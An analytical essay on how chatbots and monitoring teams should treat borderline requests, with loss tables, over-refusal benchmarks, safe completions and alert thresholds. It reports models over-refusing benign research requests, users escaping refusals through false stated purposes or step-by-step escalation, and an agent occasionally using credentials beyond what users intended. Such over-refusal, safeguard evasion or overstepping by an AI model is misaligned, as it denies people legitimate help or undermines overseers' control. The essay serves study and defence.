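A filter outside the model can usually only block a request or pass it on, so the model itself must ask the user for clarification or give a partial answer when either is needed.

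### What a question is worth

With the threshold rule's losses of 1 for a wrong refusal and 9 for a miss, a chatbot that knows nothing more should refuse to translate message A, at an expected loss of 0.5. If it can ask what the translation is for, and the answer always reveals the truth, it can translate the game scripts, refuse the real threats and avoid that loss. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the loss it causes, including the user's time and the chance that an honest user gives up, is less than 0.5.

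A question whose answer shows for certain whether a request is harmful reduces the expected loss by the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F, which are the threshold rule's expected losses from answering and from refusing.

| Probability of harm | Loss from answering | Loss from refusing | Most a question can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
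| 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Asking the user a question helps most when a request scores 0.1, the threshold at which answering and refusing are equally bad. A chatbot that asked only about requests scoring near 0.5 would miss these requests.

Asking the user for more facts about message B would not help, because no answer would change what the chatbot should do. The user has already supplied the conversation and the colleagues' history. The chatbot needs a policy on name-calling, and if it has one, it can tell the user, "I'll translate mild teasing between colleagues, but not insults from a manager to a junior." It could also ask whether the user would like a gentler version, which amounts to offering a partial answer.

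### Users who lie

People who want to send a threat have a good reason to say that it comes from a game. Suppose a share λ of them do, and honest users always tell the truth. If the chatbot translates message A whenever the user mentions a game, its expected loss is 0.5 × λ × 9 = 4.5λ, compared with 0.5 for refusing without asking. If λ is 1/20, asking reduces the expected loss by about 0.28. If λ is above 1/9, the chatbot should refuse whatever the user says, so asking doesn't help.

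Lying does less damage when the chatbot would have answered without asking. If only 5% of such requests are real threats, translating without asking has an expected loss of 0.45. Asking a question cuts this to about 0.23 if half of the people with real threats answer honestly. But few people will admit to planning a threat. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes users who hide harmful aims behind coursework or security research and then press for operational details. For grave harms, it is safer to assume that nearly everyone with a bad purpose will lie about it.

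A chatbot can make lying less useful by fitting its answer to the stated purpose. If the user says message A comes from a game, the chatbot can translate it as a line of dialogue between two named characters. Suppose this reduces the harm from a successful lie from 9 to 2. The expected loss after asking is then λ instead of 4.5λ, so asking is worthwhile as long as fewer than half of the people with real threats lie.

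To decide when to ask for clarification, a developer needs a measure of how many innocent readings a request has. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations on 315 prompts in ten languages, and used GPT-5.2 to rate the English wording of each prompt from 1 (unmistakably harmful) to 5 (harmless on its face). The prompts came from a dataset that its creators describe as entirely adversarial, yet 45 of them (14.3%) scored 4 or 5. One of these 45 is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details.

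Prompts rated 3, where the wording suggests harm but leaves room for another reading, are natural candidates for a clarifying question. But Zhang and colleagues built the scale to test whether ambiguity explained why some prompts were harder to handle safely in some languages, and they found no significant link. The ratings also come from a single model, which was instructed to choose the lower score when unsure. Like a harm score of 0.5, a 3 could mean either that a request's purpose is unclear or that its purpose is clear but only mildly objectionable.

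### Safe completions

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that training a model to either refuse or comply makes it too sensitive to wording. In their example, OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same information about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to judge its own answer instead of the user's intent. The model can answer directly, give safe general guidance without operational detail (a "safe completion"), or refuse with a brief reason and suggest alternatives.

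During training, a reply earns a reward of h × s, where h is its helpfulness and s is its safety, both between 0 and 1. Severe or definite violations of the policy get s = 0, and "borderline, low-severity violations" get a value between 0 and 1. A refusal can still count as helpful if it offers good alternatives. If a fully helpful but borderline reply gets s = 0.5, its reward is 0.5. A refusal with s = 1 earns more than that if its alternatives give it a helpfulness of 0.6, but less if they give it only 0.4. Whether the model learns to refuse borderline requests therefore depends partly on how generously the trainers grade the helpfulness of refusals.

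The safety score combines how clearly a reply breaks the policy with how much harm it could do. A definite violation gets 0 whether it is trivial or severe. It isn't obvious what score a borderline reply about something very dangerous should get.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, using a reasoning model to grade four replies to each prompt. They compared o3 with GPT-5 and also trained two smaller models that differed only in the safety method. GPT-5's replies were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and 10 points on malicious ones. The smaller pair is better evidence because o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways. In that pair, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on other prompts, except for a small decline on malicious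 requests for help with wrongdoing.

In the smaller pair, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than 1 point on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score and concrete alternatives a 3. The human comparison is more convincing. Three to five reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts. For the smaller pair, they rated the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model 30% of the time, with similar safety ratings (0.90 and 0.87).

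GPT-5's remaining failures were also milder than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Severity matters in vague cases because a policy without a sharp boundary will always produce some mistakes on borderline requests, and those mistakes should be minor.

### A question about cleaning products

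A user asks a chatbot, "Why is it dangerous to mix some cleaning products, and how bad can it get?" Most people who ask this want to stay safe, but a few may want to hurt someone, so the chatbot is uncertain about the user's intent. Even if it knew the intent, the policy's ban on "help with weapons" is too vague to settle how specific an explanation can be before it counts as help.

1. **List possible replies.** The chatbot could refuse, give safety advice (read the labels, never mix products, open a window, call a poison line), add a general explanation of why some mixtures are dangerous, or give full details.
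2. **Estimate the losses.** The figures in the table are invented and assume that 1% of the people who ask mean harm.

| Reply | Loss if the user is honest | Loss if the user means harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Safety advice only | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Advice and a general explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Full details | 0 | 500 | 5.00 |

The general explanation is best. If 20% of the users asking meant harm, safety advice alone would be slightly better (0.24 against 0.28). Refusing is never best, because safety advice helps honest users without helping those who mean harm.

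3. **Check whether to ask.** Even a perfectly informative question could save only 0.11, since the general explanation already gives honest users most of what they want. Giving full details to everyone who claimed a good purpose would pay only if fewer than about one in fifty of those who mean harm lied. The chatbot shouldn't ask.
4. **Draw the line in the policy.** More facts about the user can't show where a general explanation ends and instructions begin. OpenAI's policy draws the line at "meaningful facilitation", meaning an answer that materially lowers the barrier to harm. It allows a broad overview of how car thieves commonly work, for example. That phrase is vague too, so the policy needs sample answers on both sides of the line. For this request, a rule could allow reasons and warnings but not amounts or procedures.
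5. **Allow for stated intent.** If the user says they want to poison someone, the chatbot should refuse even the general explanation. OpenAI's policy has the same exception.
6. **Tell the user what is missing.** One sentence is enough: "I've left out specifics because they could help someone cause harm." An honest user then knows that the answer is incomplete.

### Treating like cases alike

A chatbot without a policy on name-calling still has to decide how to handle message B. In *Decision making under indeterminacy*, Williams works out what a rational person should do when a choice depends on a question with no determinate answer. In his example, Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine. A person called Omega will come out, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha can pay a small sum now to make Omega rich.

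If there were a 50% *chance* that Omega is Alpha, Alpha could average over the two possibilities. With Williams's figures, the expected value is 0 for paying and −40 for keeping the money, so Alpha should pay. But when it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha, Williams thinks there is nothing to average. On each acceptable way of making "the same person" precise, one choice is right, and Alpha may make any choice that is right on at least one of them. Williams adds a rule called Randomize, under which Alpha chooses at random, with the chance of each action equal to the share of precise meanings on which it is right.

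This rule treats like cases differently when the chatbot applies it to each request separately. Suppose half of the acceptable meanings of "abusive" include message B, and the chatbot translates B only if it isn't abusive. If two users each ask for a translation of B, the chatbot will refuse exactly one of them half of the time. If 40% of the meanings include a slightly milder insult, the chatbot will refuse the milder one and translate the harsher one 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), although no acceptable meaning includes the milder insult but excludes the harsher one.

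Williams sees a similar problem for Alpha, who could pay for Omega's benefit and later cancel the deal for half his money back. Alpha would then lose money whoever Omega is. Williams's solution is to keep a scoreboard of the precise meanings not yet ruled out. Each choice removes the meanings that would have recommended something else, and later choices must fit those that remain. So once the chatbot has translated message B, it must also translate B for the next user, along with every milder insult in the same circumstances.

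A chatbot normally starts each conversation without any record of what it told other users. Even the same prompt can get different treatment. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which 18–28% of prompts got different safety decisions when only the random seed or the sampling settings changed. A provider that wants similar cases treated alike has to keep a written policy with decided cases for the model to consult every time.

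The scoreboard doesn't stop a user from moving towards danger in small steps. In Williams's model of a sorites series, there are 100 places where the line could fall. Someone who starts at the clear end has a 99/100 chance of saying "yes" to the first item, a 98/99 chance of saying "yes" to the second, and so on. After 90 yeses, the chance of another is still 9/10. The chance of getting that far is only one in ten, but a user can open a new conversation and try again, and ten attempts would reach the ninetieth step once on average. Follow-up questions about cleaning products, each slightly more specific than the last, can form such a series. The provider therefore has to fix the stopping point in advance and apply it to the conversation as a whole.

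Williams also concludes that action under indeterminacy "does not tolerate compromise". Suppose a patient is on the border between life and death, and the doctors can give the best treatment, which is expensive, a cheap but mediocre one, or none. If the doctors merely didn't know whether the patient was alive, the mediocre treatment could be a sensible hedge. If it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, Williams rules out the mediocre treatment, because the expensive one is best if the patient counts as alive and no treatment is best if not.

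This does not necessarily rule out partial answers to requests like the one for message B. That depends on the downsides involved, and in this example even a justified refusal disadvantages the user in some way.

| Reply | Loss if B counts as abusive | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Translate as asked | 9 | 0 |
| Offer a gentler version | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Refuse | 0.5 | 1 |

Williams's account permits the gentler version because it is best if B counts as abusive. It also permits translating the message as asked, but not refusing, which is never best. If the gentler version had losses of 0.6 and 0.4, its average loss of 0.5 would still be the lowest. But Williams's account would forbid it, because refusing would be better if B counts as abusive, and translating the message as asked would be better if B doesn't.

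If operators care more about the hurt a message causes than about whether "abusive" applies, they can reject the ban on compromise. The hurt from a middling insult is a fact they can estimate, so they can compare the harm each option does and choose a compromise if it does the least. The ban applies only where the category itself matters to them, as personal survival matters to Alpha. The demand for consistency applies in either case, because if two users send the same request and only one gets help, the other has a fair complaint.

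### How often models refuse harmless requests

Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and its rate depends heavily on the model and the subject. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein research. The requests are grouped into 47 sets of three, and those in each set describe the same task but differ mainly in the protein involved. In one set, the benign version concerns a human protein, the borderline version a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and the dual-use version a bacterial toxin. Each model answered every request five times, and three other language models classified the replies. The rate of outright refusal ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models.

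The benchmark precisely defines "borderline" to mean that the organism is on a list of priority pathogens or requires a certain level of laboratory containment. It is therefore useful for measuring how models respond to official risk categories, but it doesn't test them on cases those categories don't cover.

Weidener and colleagues argue that the refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safety. They also calculate Youden's J, which is 1 for a model that refuses every risky request and no harmless one, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than earlier versions on dual-use requests, and its J was 65% lower, presumably because it refused more benign requests. However, J counts refusing a dual-use request as a success, although the benchmark presents its prompts as legitimate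 research, so a policy still has to decide whether refusing them is right.

The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others, but the test included only four Anthropic models, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 78. Nearly all of those refusals (99.8%) carried the same reason code, so Weidener and colleagues suspect that they come more from the service around the models than from case-by-case reasoning. The researchers all work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and wrote the benchmark from the point of view of people whose automated research stops when a model refuses. A wrong refusal is a much bigger problem for these users than for someone who can rephrase a question.

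Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, give a more favourable picture. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports one of the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model, but says that the model's answers are sometimes longer and more detailed than is desirable for reducing harm. For Claude Sonnet 5, it reports that the model refuses malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refuses more. These results are consistent with *RefusalBench*, which tested earlier models on one sensitive subject. A model with a low average over-refusal rate on ordinary requests can still have a high rate in biology or cybersecurity.

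Separate safeguards can also block a request that the model would have answered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.1, the general-use form, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests, which then went to an Opus model. The site is a secondary source, and its headline is misleading because the 5% includes justified triggers. Passing a request to a less capable model is still a sensible partial answer, because it gives an honest user some help while giving someone with a bad purpose less than the strongest model could.

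### Whether anyone can audit a partial answer

An auditor can count refusals fairly easily, but has to read a partial answer closely to decide whether it reveals too much. Half of the 18 frontier models that Weidener and colleagues compared often expressed reservations about dual-use requests and then helped anyway, which a count of refusals would miss. Graders also agree less about how safe an answer is than about whether it is safe. When Zhang and colleagues compared two people's ratings with GPT-5.2's, agreement was 0.80 and 0.83 on "safe" or "unsafe", but 0.69 and 0.75 on the full scale. These figures use two versions of Cohen's κ, so the gap is only a rough guide. The scale's most delicate distinction is between a partial answer with only general information and one with a few usable details.

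Auditors can easily check whether a model refused, but deciding whether it should have refused requires the same judgement about harm as assessing a partial answer, and a count of refusals leaves that judgement out. Partial answers are harder to audit, but auditors can make them easier to check by replacing a rating scale with specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer includes amounts, a procedure or help with fixing a failed attempt. People will disagree about some of these too, but they will at least be disagreeing about a specific sentence in the answer.

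A developer can also keep the refusal and improve what follows it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives while preserving the boundary between refusing and answering. An auditor can still count the refusals, and the user gets something useful. This suits the most serious categories, such as biological weapons, where one usable detail could do enormous harm and a missed violation is far worse than an unhelpful reply. For insults and household chemistry, graded answers justify the extra auditing.

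## Monitoring and sending cases to human review

A team that monitors a whole service has thousands of scores for conversations, agents' logs and alerts, whereas a chatbot deciding whether to answer a request needs only that request's score. The team has to estimate how much harm the scored items contain and choose which ones people should read.

### Adding up scores

Suppose a monitor reads 100 logs, each from a different agent, and scores every one at 0.1. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, about ten of the logs are harmful. If the logs are also independent, the chance that none is harmful is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so the team should start reviewing them. If the scores are degrees of membership, each log fits the harmful category only slightly, and the team would find no clearly harmful log even if it read all 100.

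The scores add up to 10 either way, but labeling that sum "10 expected incidents" on a dashboard is correct only if the scores are probabilities, not degrees. If they are rater shares, 10 is the number of logs we would expect raters to call harmful if one randomly chosen rater judged each log. That helps with planning reviewers' work, but it isn't a count of harmful logs.

Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of harmful items even when the items are related, but the total can then mislead. Suppose the 100 scores belong to 100 steps of one agent's task, and whether each step was harmful depends on whether the user owned the files that the agent was deleting. There is a 90% chance that no step was harmful and a 10% chance that all of them were. The expected number of harmful steps is still 10, although the true number must be 0 or 100. Asking the user whether they owned the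 files would settle all 100 steps.

Small errors also add up when a team sums scores to estimate how many conversations are harmful. If a service has a million conversations a day and an average score of 0.01, the team will estimate 10,000 harmful ones. If the true rate is one in a thousand, there are only 1,000. An average error of 0.009 per conversation rarely changes a blocking decision, but it makes this total ten times too high. Teams that sum scores therefore need to check calibration at the very bottom of the scale, where most of their traffic is.

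Slight harms can combine into a serious one. A hundred barely abusive remarks from a manager to one employee may amount to clear harassment, while the same remarks to a hundred different people may not. Adding up how abusive each remark is gives the same total in both cases, so the monitor has to score the manager's messages to that employee as a single item.

### What reviewers can settle

Suppose a review queue holds 100 messages with scores of about 0.5. Sixty are like message A, the possible threat, and forty are like message B, the clown insult. Reviewers who see the surrounding conversations can settle the first sixty, and will find about thirty real threats. They still won't be able to settle the other forty, and if two reviewers each flag half of those at random, they will disagree on about twenty.

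| Disagreements between two reviewers | 60 like A | 40 like B | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, both guessing | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Context shown | 0 | 20 | 20 |

With the context shown, the reviewers agree on 80% of the queue, and Cohen's κ is 0.6. Neither has made a mistake, so their disagreement doesn't show that they need more training. A third reviewer would break every tie, but the verdicts would be just as random, and the same message could get the opposite verdict next week. Reviewers need information to decide messages like A, but for messages like B they need a rule or someone with the authority to make one.

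Reviewers often lack both context and authority. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a moderator says that even a solid policy can be hard to apply because "there's so much missing context", some of which moderators can't get. Review tools may not display everything relevant, and moderators who spend longer on an ambiguous case can damage the performance figures their employers judge them by. *CoPE* describes frontline reviewers on large platforms as largely forbidden to use discretion. Their policies tell them when to escalate a case, but the teams that handle escalations are slow and can review only a tiny fraction of decisions.

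Those teams can cover many more messages if they rule on types of message instead of one message at a time. If the forty messages consist of name-calling between colleagues, sarcasm about someone's work and mock threats between friends, three rulings might settle most of them.

The dashboard can also store two probabilities for each message, one that it is clearly harmful and one that it is borderline. For this queue, they add up to an expected 30 clear cases and 40 borderline ones, so the manager can estimate roughly how many threats to expect and how much work to send to the policy team. A merged score gives a total of 50 "harmful" messages, from which the manager can't estimate either.

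### Whether models can sort the queue

Hu's abstention results suggest that low confidence is a reasonable way to choose cases for human review, but low confidence doesn't show what each case needs from the reviewer.

Human review does not always save the most on the comments that divide people most. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* assumes a cost of 5 for a miss, 1 for a wrong removal and 0.5 for a human review. If the rater share is used as the probability in the threshold rule, review costs less than both leaving a comment up and removing it only when the share is between 0.1 and 0.5. Review saves the most, 0.33, at a share of 1/6. At 0.5, where raters are most divided, removing the comment costs the same as reviewing it.

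The paper tested two ways of choosing comments for review, using a cheap commercial model and 142,658 public comments. One used the model's confidence, and the other asked the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat, and measured how uncertain its answers were. The six questions were much better at finding the comments that divided raters most, with an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.46 for the model's confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen disputed comment ranks above a randomly chosen undisputed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For reducing costs, the model's confidence worked fairly well, while the six questions did about as well as choosing at random.

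Using the model's confidence to select cases for review worked partly by accident, because its scores were so inflated that a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a rater share of 0.24, near the threshold of 1/6 where review saves the most. An operator with calibrated probabilities should instead calculate the expected saving from review. The calculation counts the cost of each review separately. When a ruling on one insult settles hundreds of later ones, the cost per message falls to almost nothing, and review can be worthwhile even where a single review would save nothing.

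The six questions failed on a collection of hate speech from another platform, where their AUROC for finding disputed comments was 0.52. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tried a different approach on the same collection. They had five copies of one language model decide whether to keep or remove each comment and justify the verdict. They instructed each copy to emphasise a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. They then compared the verdicts and the meanings of the justifications, counting the verdicts as agreeing if at least four of the five matched, and sorted 1,000 comments into four patterns. Human disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the spread of people's ratings of each comment.

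| Pattern | Justifications | Verdicts | Suggested meaning | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Agree | Safe to automate | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | Different | Agree | Verdict holds from several perspectives | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Split | Conflict of values | 127 | 0.81 |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Split | Missing context, ambiguity or noise | 635 | 0.73 |

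The patterns predicted which comments would be in the quarter that divided people most with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for votes alone and 0.68 for differences between the justifications alone. A classifier trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement did about as well, at 0.73. Results were similar with two other language models, but the advantage disappeared when all five copies had identical instructions.

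This is a modest improvement as a way of finding disputed comments. Most of the difference in the table comes from whether the verdicts agree. Human disagreement averages about 0.74 where the verdicts split and 0.38 where they agree. Among split verdicts, the similarity of the justifications accounts for a difference of only 0.08. The comments labelled safe to automate also divided people more than those in the other agreement pattern, but 41 comments are too few to establish much.

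The evidence that the patterns separate missing context from contested standards is much weaker. Wawer and Chudziak first call convergent disagreement the signature of irreducible value pluralism, but later concede that their method can't determine why people disagree. In their example, a comment claims that "these people" have lost touch with reality and are destroying everything "we" built. The copies noticed the same features but split over whether to remove the comment. A conflict between protecting a group and protecting political speech could explain the split, but so could missing context, since nobody knows who "these people" are.

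The scheme could easily misclassify messages A and B. All five copies might write that message A is either a threat or a line from a game, then guess differently. Their justifications would be similar but their verdicts split, which the scheme attributes to values. With message B, one copy might write about office hierarchy and another about humour, which the scheme attributes to missing context or noise. A better test would be to rerun the method with the surrounding conversation included. If the scheme's explanations are right, many of the disagreements with different justifications should disappear, and most of those with similar justifications should remain.

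*RuleSafe-VL* tests more directly whether models can detect missing context. It calls a case "underdetermined" if a missing fact, such as the audience or the purpose of an image, could change the verdict. Human experts scored 88.9 out of 100 at telling these cases from decidable ones, and the best of ten models scored 64.5. An explicit breakdown of the rules improved most models' scores, but by no more than 5.5 points. The benchmark can't show whether models can identify cases like message B, because its experts removed any case where the policy itself supported incompatible readings. For now, models can find the context, but a person who has seen it should decide whether the case needs facts or a ruling.

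### Incident counts that move with the threshold

Suppose a company's monitor scores 100,000 agent logs every month, and the agents behave the same way all year. The number of alerts depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Alerts per month |
|---|---|
| 0.94 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 900 |

If the company lowers its threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 in June, alerts more than double. A safety policy that requires a pause after 200 alerts in a month would then take effect, although the agents are no worse than in May. The company can also make the agents look safer by changing the scores. If it keeps the threshold at 0.8 but corrects overconfident scores with a temperature of 2, only logs that used to score at least 0.94 will raise an alert, and the count will fall from 120 to 40.

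Something similar happened to American statistics on child sexual abuse material. In 2025, Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports of suspected material found while scanning public web data for training AI models. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 of them, about one in 250, and retracted the rest. The scans compared files with a database of known images. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold". Such a threshold can be sensible when missing a real case would be terrible, and in this case reviewers could settle the doubt by looking at the files.

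NCMEC, the American centre that receives reports of child sexual exploitation, described a sharp rise in reports connected with generative AI, to more than 1.5 million in 2025. The total was misleading because reports were counted before anyone had reviewed them. About 1.1 million came from Amazon's scans and contained no information that anyone could act on. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes how news coverage treated the reports as a surge in AI-generated material, when many concerned known images in training data. Amazon had filed its reports through a separate account for AI projects, so they were easy to exclude from the total.

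**Alerts about a laboratory's own agents.** Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company filters alerts about its own coding agents before investigating them. An AI monitor raises about 10,000 alerts a week. Other models remove common kinds of false alarm and summarise the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Staff then weigh several factors when deciding how much effort to spend on an odd behaviour. They are more likely to set up a large investigation for a major problem, and less likely to pursue a rare failure with no clear path to catastrophe. Neither the monitor nor the staff found any action that would contribute significantly to the sabotage risks the report considers. A chart of the same week could therefore show 10,000 alerts, 20 transcripts or no serious incidents, depending on which stage it counts.

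A count at the end of such a process also depends on how severe an event must be to qualify. After some of its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and a second scan found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others "of similar or worse severity". Four is the right count for that level of severity, but a reader can't infer from it how many milder events there were.

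A low alert count can also mean that nobody was measuring. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's safety classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so this traffic would have produced no alerts, whatever the contractors typed.

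Whenever the threshold or the classifier changes, the team should run the old and new versions on the same month of logs and publish both counts. If June has 120 alerts under the old threshold and 250 under the new one, readers can see that the new threshold caused the increase.

The team can also estimate the number of harmful logs without relying on a threshold by reviewing a random sample from each range of scores. A team that reads only its alerts cannot make this estimate. In the example, 99,100 logs score below 0.5. If reviewers read 500 of these and find one harmful log, the estimate for the whole range is about 200, but with only one found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 1,100.

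Safety policies should base their triggers on confirmed events above a stated severity, since the number of alerts is so easy to change. Some of those events will still be borderline. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude Opus 4.6 very occasionally used login credentials in ways the user hadn't intended, and people could disagree about which of these cases count as incidents. A team can report clear and borderline events separately. Suppose a policy requires a pause after five incidents, and a month has three clear ones and four borderline ones. The total could be anywhere from three to seven, so the team can't tell from the count whether to pause. Five clear incidents would require a pause however the borderline ones were classified. The policy should name someone to decide when the borderline cases could change the outcome, preferably someone outside the team whose work would stop.

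Such policies can avoid numbers. Anthropic, for example, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals separately with laws that define such terms by specific thresholds. Nobody can manipulate a plain meaning by adjusting a setting, but it gives a company more room to argue that a particular event doesn't qualify.

### A procedure for monitoring and review

1. **Log both quantities.** For each item, record the probability that it is clearly harmful, the probability that it is borderline, and the severity of its worst plausible reading. Record the versions of the classifier, policy and threshold too, and which context the classifier saw. If the classifier gives only one score, keep it under its own name and let reviewers supply the rest for the items they read.

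2. **Route each case by the source of the doubt.** Get the missing context first. If that settles the case, close it. If nobody can obtain the context, use the threshold rule with the best available probability and severity. If the facts are known and the reviewer thinks the opposite verdict would also be reasonable, which is the question from the labelling procedure, send the case to whoever owns the policy. For grave harms, restrict the content or stop the agent while the case is open.

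3. **Keep settled borderline cases as precedents.** Record the message, the relevant facts, the verdict, the reason and who decided. Suppose the policy team has blocked message 40 in the row of insults and allowed message 60. Reviewers can then block anything harsher than message 40 and allow anything milder than message 60, as long as the circumstances are the same. The line could still fall in any of 20 places between them. If each new ruling concerns the middle of the gap, five rulings at most will fix it.

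Real cases differ in more than harshness, so precedents will settle less than this, and they can conflict. They also become outdated as language changes. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that AI can only draw on the past, so moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and people who interpret a community's values. A successful appeal should prompt a review of the precedent as well as the case.

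4. **Track disagreement separately from error.** To measure error, mix in cases whose facts later became known and whose verdict is clear, and count how often each reviewer gets them wrong. To measure disagreement, give some borderline cases to two reviewers who can't see each other's verdicts. In the queue of 100, suppose each reviewer also makes mistakes on 5% of the messages like A. They will then disagree on about 6 of those 60 messages and 20 of the 40 like B. Training could remove the 6 disagreements, but the 20 will continue until someone makes a ruling. After that, a reviewer who departs from the ruling has made an error, and the team can count it as one.
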